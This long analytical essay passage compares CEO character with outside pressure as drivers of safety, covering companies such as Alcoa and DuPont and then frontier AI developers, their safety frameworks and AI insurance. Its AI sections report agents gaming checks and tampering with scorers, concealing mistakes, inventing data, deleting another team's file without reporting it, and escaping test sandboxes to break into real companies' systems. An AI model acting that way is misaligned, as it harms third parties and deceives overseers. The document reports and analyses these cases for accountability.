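Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, used a measure closer to values, ratings of American companies' social responsibility. These ratings cover employees, the environment and products, among other things. Across 1,199 CEOs at 819 companies, they attributed about 30 per cent of the variation in the ratings to the CEO. The figure was 27 per cent when they looked only at cases where the previous CEO had died, fallen ill or retired naturally, so the result does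 not depend on boards hiring a new CEO to carry out a change they had already planned.

Their method compares each CEO with the one before and usually produces larger CEO effects than the methods in the table. Hambrick and Quigley had used it to attribute 38.5 per cent of the variation in profits to CEOs. The ratings also mostly record policies and known problems, and a company with an excellent safety policy can still have a dangerous factory. Injuries and dangerous products are more likely to appear among a company's listed problems than among its good works, and CEOs had less influence on the list of problems (21 per cent) than on any other part of the ratings the researchers examined.

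The best-known study of CEOs and product safety is about their pay. A stock option lets a CEO buy shares later at today's price. Suppose a CEO has options on a million shares at $50. If a hurried product launch lifts the price to $70, the options are worth $20 million. If the product turns out to be dangerous and the price falls to $30, the options are worth nothing, just as they would have been if the price had stayed at $50. A CEO who owned a million shares outright would have lost $20 million. Gilroy (2015) explains in *Throwing caution to the wind* that boards grant options because they expect CEOs to be too cautious about their own income, reputation and jobs.

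Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, found that companies that paid their CEOs more in options were later more likely to recall products, and did so more often. They studied two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely, according to Public Citizen, and averaged each CEO's pay over two years. An increase in options from 25 to 75 per cent of pay was associated with a 35 per cent higher probability of a recall, as quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). If that is a proportional increase, a company with a 20 per cent chance of a recall each year would have a 27 per cent chance.

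The link between stock options and recalls is a correlation, and boards that want a risky strategy may both grant more options and launch more dangerous products. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. Even if options do cause recalls, the study is evidence about incentives, because it suggests that the same person would run a more dangerous company if paid more in options.

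The link between stock options and recalls was weaker when the CEO was the founder or had been in the job for a long time. Founders may care more about the company's reputation or its customers. They also tend to own a lot of its shares, so they lose money when a recall lowers the share price. The result means that options change founders' behaviour less, but it does not mean that companies run by founders have fewer recalls.

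Other researchers have studied leadership closer to the workers, using questionnaires to measure "safety climate", the shared impression workers have of how much their managers care about safety when it conflicts with speed. Michael Christian and colleagues combined 90 studies in 2009 and found that groups with a better safety climate had fewer accidents. This doesn't establish that caring managers prevent injuries, because workers who have just seen a colleague hurt are likely to doubt that their managers care. Jeremy Beus and colleagues found in a 2010 meta-analysis that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries.

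Experiments avoid that problem. At a maintenance centre for heavy equipment, Dov Zohar gave some supervisors weekly reports on how often they talked to their workers about safety, and gave the same reports to the supervisors' managers. His results, published in 2002, showed that minor injuries fell among those supervisors' workers but not among the others. The supervisors' behaviour clearly mattered. Their managers had begun to monitor it, but their characters presumably stayed the same.

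### Alcoa and du Pont

Paul O'Neill is the most famous example of a leader improving safety. He became CEO of the aluminium company Alcoa in 1987 and made preventing injuries his first priority. Alcoa's rate of injuries that kept people off work fell from 1.86 per 100 workers in 1987 to about 0.2 in 2000. In a workforce of 50,000, that would mean about 100 such injuries a year instead of 930, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

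American workplaces in general were also becoming safer. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, injuries and illnesses that kept people off work fell from 3.0 to 1.8 per 100 workers in private industry between 1992 and 2000, a drop of 40 per cent. If Alcoa's rate had fallen by the same proportion, it would have ended up at about 1.1, so O'Neill probably deserves credit for much of the further improvement. Alcoa was already safer than the average company, so he had less obvious need to act than most CEOs. That makes his decision to act better evidence of character than most such decisions.

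Part of the fall may have come from injuries going unreported. A CEO who asks about every injury gives managers a reason to make the workplace safer, but also a reason not to report injuries. O'Neill took concealment seriously, but it still happened nine years into his campaign. In 1996 he dismissed a senior executive after learning that fumes had made workers ill at a plant in Ciudad Acuña, Mexico, and that headquarters had not received a proper report.

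An older example is Éleuthère Irénée du Pont, who started building gunpowder mills in Delaware in 1802. Each had three thick stone walls and a light roof and front, so that an explosion would blow outwards over the creek. The company was issuing safety rules by 1811, and it gave pensions to widows after an explosion in 1818 killed more than thirty people. Still, 288 explosions at the mills killed 228 people between 1802 and 1921, or nearly two deaths a year. Without the number of workers and comparable figures for rival mills, nobody can say whether that was a good record.

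The founder and his family lived beside the mills. The 1818 explosion injured his wife, and another killed his son Alexis in 1857. The family would have had good reason to build thick walls even if they had cared nothing for their workers. In terms of the earlier model, living there raised the owners' share of the harm, so the case is at least as much about incentives as about character.

Famous cases also mislead because people choose them for their success. If a hundred CEOs announce that safety comes first and injuries fall sharply at five of their companies, business schools will teach those five. Hardly anyone writes about the other ninety-five, which would show how much difference a sincere CEO usually makes.

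A company can also protect some people and harm others. DuPont had a worldwide reputation for workplace safety and sold safety advice to other companies. In 2005 it agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the US Environmental Protection Agency's allegations that it had withheld information about the health risks of PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. PFOA had got into drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. When employees were injured, DuPont lost working days and paid more for insurance, but for decades it paid almost nothing for its neighbours' exposure to the chemical.

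### Inspectors, newspapers and investors

The evidence on outside pressure is better, partly because governments sometimes choose at random whom to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected workplaces later had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

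A larger federal trial gave a similar result, which suggests that the first finding was not peculiar to one state. The programme sent inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures, which received the team's report on it. In a 2023 article, Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a reduction of about 9 per cent.

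Publicity seems to extend an inspection's effect to companies that were not inspected. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending local newspapers press releases about workplaces with serious violations, generally only when the penalties were at least $40,000, according to slides by Johnson (2022). A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is unlikely to differ much from one with a $39,000 penalty, except that newspapers hear about the first. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared what happened at other workplaces after penalties just above and just below this cutoff.

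According to Duke University's summary, compliance at other nearby workplaces improved by 73 per cent after a press release, and they also had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much. The 73 per cent refers to compliance, so it is not comparable with the 9 per cent from the inspection studies, which refers to injuries. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers responded to the press releases because they feared how their workers would react, and the American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and fewer local newspapers might reduce the effect.

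Pressure from investors and lenders can make workplaces more dangerous. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in 2016 that injury rates rose when companies had more debt or suddenly lost cash, and fell when cash unexpectedly came in. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel reported in 2017 that injury rates were roughly 5 to 15 per cent higher at companies that only just met stock analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them easily. Managers trying to meet the forecasts seem to have increased workloads and cut spending on safety.

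The connection was stronger where unions were weak and where a company's insurance premiums depended less on its injury claims. This is fairly direct evidence for the argument about incentives, because managers under the same pressure took fewer risks with their workers when an injury would cost the company more.

### Which has the larger effect?

Within one company, an exceptional leader can probably do more than an inspector. Alcoa's injury rate fell by almost 90 per cent under O'Neill, while an average inspection reduces injuries by about 9 per cent. These figures aren't a fair comparison, because people cite O'Neill for his success, while the inspection average includes inspections that changed nothing. A fair comparison would need the average change in injuries when one ordinary CEO replaces another, which none of these studies of leaders measures.

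Outside pressure also reaches more companies. Suppose an exceptional new leader halves injuries at a company that accounts for 5 per cent of its industry's total. The industry's injuries fall by 2.5 per cent. Inspectors could prevent as many injuries without an exceptional leader by visiting 28 per cent of the industry's workplaces, with each visit reducing injuries there by 9 per cent.

Character probably matters less than these studies of leaders suggest. The researchers measured pay, ownership, length of service, or who was in charge, and a CEO's effect on a company combines values with skill, experience and luck. The ratings of social responsibility come closest to measuring values, but they are also the least direct measure of injuries.

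But nearly all of this research is about companies that already had to obey safety laws, insure their workers and defend themselves in court. If the earlier model is right, character could have had large effects on safety in 1885 even if its effects in such companies are small. The inspection studies are limited in a similar way, because they measured the effect of one more inspection in a country that already had inspectors. Having inspectors at all probably prevents many more injuries than one extra inspection does.

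There is some evidence that leaders matter more when they have more freedom. Quigley and Hambrick cite earlier research that found a far larger CEO effect on profits in the United States than in Japan, where custom leaves executives less room to act alone. In industries that give CEOs a lot of discretion, Wernicke and colleagues attributed 33 per cent of the variation in social responsibility to the CEO, compared with 27 per cent in industries that give them little. The difference is modest, but even the CEOs with the most discretion ran listed American companies and had to answer to boards, regulators and lawyers.

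## Do AI companies' safety records follow their leaders' values?

Founders still lead most of the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Elon Musk founded xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta. On Mukunda's theory, leaders like these could make a large difference. Their companies also hire from the same pool of researchers, train models in similar ways and compete for many of the same customers. If leaders' values strongly shape safety, the companies' safety records should differ in ways that these shared circumstances cannot explain.

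### What the leaders said and built

Founders' public warnings about AI are evidently a poor guide to what they will do next. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Musk had asked for more that March, when he signed an open letter calling on every laboratory to pause training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but he incorporated xAI the same month.

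Altman and Amodei also set up company structures that were supposed to protect safety when it conflicted with profit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary under the non-profit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. The non-profit would receive anything above the cap.

Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research. He and several colleagues left around the end of 2020, largely over how to make powerful models safe, and founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. In 2023 Anthropic announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. Anthropic says a large enough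 majority of the other shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's structure was tested first, on 17 November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days the board appointed Emmett Shear, who had argued publicly for slowing AI development, as interim chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

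A law firm that reviewed Altman's five-day removal for OpenAI's new board concluded that the old directors had lost trust in him and had not acted out of concern about the safety of the company's products. The removal is the closest the AI industry has come to replacing one founder with another, but it was too short to affect any model. It showed that a board with full legal power to replace a founder may be unable to use it, because the staff and the main investor could take most of the company's value elsewhere.

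In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's control of the company, but it changed the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring, completed in October 2025, turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on returns. The non-profit kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the power to appoint and dismiss directors. State officials helped to preserve a safeguard that OpenAI's leaders had been ready to give up. By contrast, xAI started as a benefit corporation and dropped that status in 2024.

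### Promises to pause

Most leading companies have published a safety framework, a set of rules about which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI followed that December, Google DeepMind in 2024 and Meta in 2025.

All four companies have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to the twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The third version of Anthropic's framework replaced the promise with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Axios interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to weaken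 before governments had built a lasting replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

The companies can argue for making their promises conditional because one company stopping alone may do little to reduce the total risk. Suppose four companies contribute equally to some risk, and one of them stops. If its customers went without, the total risk would fall by 25 per cent. If rivals took over four-fifths of its business at the same level of risk, the total would fall by only 5 per cent. If those rivals were also a quarter more dangerous per customer, the total would not fall.

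But a promise that lapses when a competitor is less careful will probably lapse when it matters, because a company with a dangerous new model nearly always has a competitor close behind. One of the index's reviewers complained that all the developers now had some condition like this. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause too. All three made their support conditional on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that outsiders could verify. None of the three specified what would trigger or end a pause.

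Leaders who had disagreed enough to found rival companies thus ended up with similar conditions, apparently because of competition. The New York lighting companies faced the same problem in 1889, when a firm that paid to bury its wires could lose that street's customers to one that did not.

### What the Safety Index measures

The institute gave seven outside experts a file of evidence on nine companies, organised under 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer gave letter grades in some areas, and the indicators had no fixed weights. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where 4.3 is an A+. The table shows the overall results and those for three of the six areas.

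| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F |
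| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | D- | F |

The three companies whose leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction ranked highest. Meta and xAI could also afford large safety teams, so money cannot fully explain the ranking. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and they cited reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors on a large scale. xAI had chosen to market Grok as less restricted than its rivals, so in this case a leader's preferences plausibly affected the harm.

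Leaders' values and their companies' grades match partly because of how the institute built the index. One indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey. A company whose leader talks about danger will therefore score better even if its models are no safer. However, the reviewers did write that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match those companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

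Of the three areas in the table, the top three companies differ most in governance and least in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people. Anthropic is a full grade ahead of OpenAI in governance and level with it in existential safety. Amodei's values may explain the lead in governance, but they have not led to a better plan for control, and nobody yet knows how to write one. The institute had to assume that the companies' own reports were truthful, and its evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before most of that year's known incidents came to light.

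### How often do the models cheat?

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures models' behaviour rather than companies' policies. One of its 17 benchmarks tests how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

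| Model | Company | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The rates for two of Google's models differ by 54.8 percentage points, more than the 50.1 points between OpenAI's best model and xAI's. Hassabis runs the laboratory that made both Google models, so his values cannot explain the difference. Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and the Gemini 4 models belong to a later generation, so size, cost and training methods are likelier causes. Anthropic's rate is also much lower for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5. A leader can still decide how much to spend on correcting a fault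 once somebody has measured it.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, and if the figure for Gemini 4 Neon is equally uncertain, their order could be due to chance too. Gray Swan has possible conflicts of interest. It pays for its public tests but sells private ones to AI developers, much as Merrill's laboratory depended on fees from manufacturers. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models scored best. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test to check the scores.

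The companies rank differently on different tests. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, using an automated monitor that could miss some cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates of 11.4 to 14.1 per cent for three OpenAI models and 7.8 to 9.1 per cent for two of Anthropic's.

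Anthropic did much worse in a further British test the following month. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions online. *Los agentes de OpenAI y Anthropic ya mintieron en una prueba* (2026), from the blog TIC's en la Web, which is not a strong source, attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's model and two to OpenAI's. All 19 happened in 10 of the 122 runs, so a few unusual runs could have produced most of the gap. Someone who judged the two founders by their models' behaviour would have preferred Amodei in July and Altman in August.

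### The incidents of 2026

Models from four of the companies also broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that year. In July, OpenAI agents got out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to do better on the test. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between July and September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. The paper judges that they recklessly ignored signs that their targets were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

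Four companies with very different leaders had the same kind of accident within a few months, which suggests a common technical cause. All four use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a scorer rewards successful attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If honest work passes a test 60% of the time and a trick passes 90% of the time, training tends to strengthen the trick, whatever the company's founder wants. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

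A company is still responsible for noticing the problem even if other companies use the same methods, and UK AISI thought that a model's tendency to cheat depended heavily on how its developer trained it. But the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all approved tests whose barriers failed.

The companies had more control over what they told people afterwards. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its part on July 21. OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, who published their findings in August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that they spent six days on the premises and that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report identifies.

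In September OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six that included attempts to conceal mistakes and invent data (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* quotes the company as saying that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

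OpenAI's 19 published cases don't show that it is the most dangerous company, because companies differ in how many of their incidents they find and report. If two companies each have 40 incidents, and one finds and reports 20 while the other finds and reports 4, the more careful company will appear five times as bad. A leader's values could show most easily in what a company discloses, because it can often keep an internal failure secret. But OpenAI became more open after a victim had gone public, when it had an obvious interest in looking responsible.

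### Contracts and delays

Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence of character. Anthropic was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. xAI has committed itself to military work "without ideological constraints", a phrase quoted in the Safety Index. Anthropic's refusal is the clearest example among the AI companies of the standard set out earlier, a costly choice that a rival in a similar position declined to make.

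Amodei refused to allow some uses of Anthropic's AI, but he did not control the rest. When an interviewer asked about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the system had been used. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a person had made the final decision. The safety of Edison's lamps likewise depended on contractors and landlords he never met, though he could at least have inspected the wiring.

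Anthropic also held back its Mythos model in the spring of 2026 because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, then released a version with more safeguards to the public in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered even that version suspended on national security grounds. Such delays cost sales, but they also protect the company from lawsuits and government action. After that summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *Anthropic has some alignment problems*.

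By November, people at both Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that such measures were enough. For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

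OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Internal use matters because a company's own staff can give a model access to its code and computers before any outsider tests it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some of its external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. No other company disclosed how its testing related to internal use.

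The two dozen sources were anonymous, and their accounts cannot show how many of the thousands of employees agree. Still, the same fears had arisen at two companies with rival founders and different structures, which is hard to explain by either founder's character. Anthropic has also gone public since the summer's incidents, so its managers will now face the stock-market pressure that Caskey and Ozel linked to higher injury rates, and they will find it harder to delay a model.

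### What would settle it?

Nobody publishes how much harm each company's models do per unit of use. If one company's agents caused 19 incidents in 10 million tasks and another's caused 4 in 1 million, the second company's would be about twice as dangerous per task. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about misbehaving agents from public posts, and its automated classifier rated 121 of them severe. These reports are unverified and have no count of the tasks that went well, so they have the same weakness as the lists of people killed by electric wires in the 1880s.

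Outsiders also have too little information about the companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute could not assess how well the companies protect their models from theft, because the companies rarely disclose this. Six days inside OpenAI gave outsiders enough time to study one incident, but not to compare the company with its rivals. Some companies have since agreed to admit outside assessors for longer, and all the American companies discussed here have promised the White House that they will hire auditors.

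The most useful evidence would be a change of leader for reasons unrelated to safety, such as illness or unexpected death, at a company whose models independent testers had measured before and after. None of the five companies has had such a change since this testing began. The best substitute is the founding of Anthropic, because its founders left OpenAI with the same technical training and entered the same business. Anthropic has since done better than OpenAI on governance and disclosure. But like OpenAI, it made its promise to pause conditional, and its models broke into outside systems. Its models also cheated more often than OpenAI's latest models in Gray Swan's test.

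Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the founders, because employees choose which company to work for. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. If enough people like him do the same, Anthropic could become the more careful company because of its staff, though Amodei's reputation presumably helps to attract them.

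Companies also copy one another, which can hide a founder's influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but governments were asking for such policies at the time, and the companies might have written them anyway. If Anthropic's example persuaded them, Amodei's choice made all three companies more alike, and comparing them would understate its effect. Comparisons could also understate the effect of a bad example. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

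## Are insurers, standards bodies and courts yet disciplining AI companies?

Most insurance for AI accidents comes from policies that do not mention AI. A business's general liability policy pays when the business injures someone or damages their property, so it normally also pays when an AI system caused the harm. Insurers call this "silent" cover. New York's fire insurers had the same problem with arc lamps in 1881.

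*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of an AI camera system that checks goods on a production line. If the system is miscalibrated, it can pass thousands of defective products before anyone notices, and the insurer then receives thousands of claims at once.

Claims that arrive together are much harder to insure than separate ones. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1-in-100 chance of a $1 million claim this year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 10 claims, costing $10 million, and will very rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 use the same AI model and a single defect would affect them all, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1-in-100 chance each year of owing $1 billion. This danger is realistic because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 per cent of the models that businesses pay to use, according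 to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

The report gives an unusually detailed account of AI insurance, but many of its authors have a stake in the subject. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and writes one of the safety standards the report compares. Three of the authors work there according to a footnote, though the title page lists four. Others work for insurers, insurance brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

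In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording for most American liability policies, offered insurers three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms, including libel. The other two exclude only some of these. The definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, which includes nearly every chatbot and agent.

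By April, five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had already filed to use these forms or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). By the middle of the year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. That number counts filings, so it does not show how many policies contain an exclusion.

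John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His concern is reasonable, even though brokers earn money by selling cover. If an engineer checks and uses a design partly drafted by a chatbot, and the finished product later breaks and hurts someone, lawyers could argue for years about whether the injury arose out of generative AI.

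### Do exclusions make anyone more careful?

Suppose a business with $2 million in assets uses an AI system that does $5 million of harm, and the victims always sue and win. The table shows what happens under three kinds of insurance. As before, f is the share of the harm that the business has a financial reason to prevent.

| Insurance | Victims receive | f |
|---|---|---|
| Silent cover at a flat premium | $5 million | 0 |
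| Exclusion for AI | $2 million | 0.4 |
| Cover priced after inspection | $5 million | 1 |

An exclusion can therefore make a business more careful, but the business's victims lose $3 million. Priced cover is better for both safety and compensation if the insurer can tell a careful business from a careless one.

The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, and those businesses can recover their losses from the developer only if a contract or a court allows it. Some contracts do, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses a promise to cover certain losses of other parties without an upper limit. As insurers exclude AI, more customers will have reason to demand such promises, which would leave developers bearing more of the harm.

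A few insurers now sell specialist policies for AI failures such as invented facts, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest business users will need ten to a hundred times as much cover. They want insurers to set premiums using technical tests, including "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A business whose agent resisted more attacks would pay less.

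But they also advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model. That protects the insurer from the billion-dollar year in the earlier example, but it also means that the premium gives the model's developer no direct reason to fix the model. Claims would also be hard to settle, because without good technical records nobody may be able to tell whether the model or the customer's set-up caused an error.

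Insurers have little power over the richest AI developers. In the 1880s a mill owner had to take an insurer's threat to cancel seriously, because one uninsured fire could ruin him. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and its insurance did not cover the whole amount. A $50 million policy would have paid a thirtieth of it. Anthropic could afford the rest because it had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company with that much money can cover ordinary losses itself, so it does not need to accept an insurer's conditions.

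Anthropic might not find an insurer for the largest losses. Its prospectus warns that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence by itself, but the arithmetic supports it. If Anthropic were liable for a catastrophe that did $2 trillion of damage, its $131 billion would cover less than 7 per cent.

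Trout and colleagues suggest that the developers could form a mutual insurer for such risks, with government support for the worst cases. The New England factory mutuals are an encouraging precedent, but they insured hundreds of mills and could drop a careless one. A mutual with five or six developers would lose a large part of its income if it expelled one.

Nobody seems to have published independent evidence that an insurance premium has changed how a leading developer trains, tests or releases a model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mostly describes what insurers should do, and its examples of insurers improving safety come from other industries. In a paper for the think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) describes insurers as withdrawing from AI and proposes four government measures to build an insurance market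 for it. Insurers may be making some of the developers' customers more careful, but they have probably had very little effect on the developers themselves.

### What do standards require about invented facts?

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund rule that did not exist. A Canadian tribunal later ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. Such false statements, usually called hallucinations, are among the best-known failures of AI models, so they are a good test of what existing standards require.

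The table compares three of them, based on the analysis by Trout and colleagues. ISO 42001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization, which is unrelated to the Insurance Services Office. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency formerly called the Bureau of Standards. AIUC-1 comes from Trout's employer.

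| | What it requires about invented facts | Certification | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Does not mention them; the company must define and document its own checks | Yes | Probably every five years |
| NIST framework | Names the problem and recommends ways to measure and reduce it, but requires nothing | No | Every few years |
| AIUC-1 | Specific safeguards, such as filters that compare answers with source material, and a pass in outside tests | Yes | Every three months |

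A company could therefore hold an ISO 42001 certificate while its chatbot regularly invented refund rules, as long as it had documented how it checked its systems. The certificate is more like an audit of a factory's records than a test of its switches. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate, about a year and a half before it disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

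AIUC-1 is the closest to an Underwriters Laboratories listing, because it depends on how a product performs in tests. But no group as influential as the fire insurers and city inspectors requires it yet. It also applies to businesses that sell or use AI agents and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so it would not directly make Anthropic or OpenAI change anything.

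AI standards are also much harder to keep current than electrical ones. Underwriters Laboratories investigated a device for detecting dangerous electrical arcs in 1995 and published a standard for it in 1996, and the National Electrical Code required the device in 1999. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, it would double twelve times in the four years that process took, an increase of about 4,000-fold. AIUC-1's quarterly revisions are a sensible response, though anyone trying to comply has to keep up with changing requirements.

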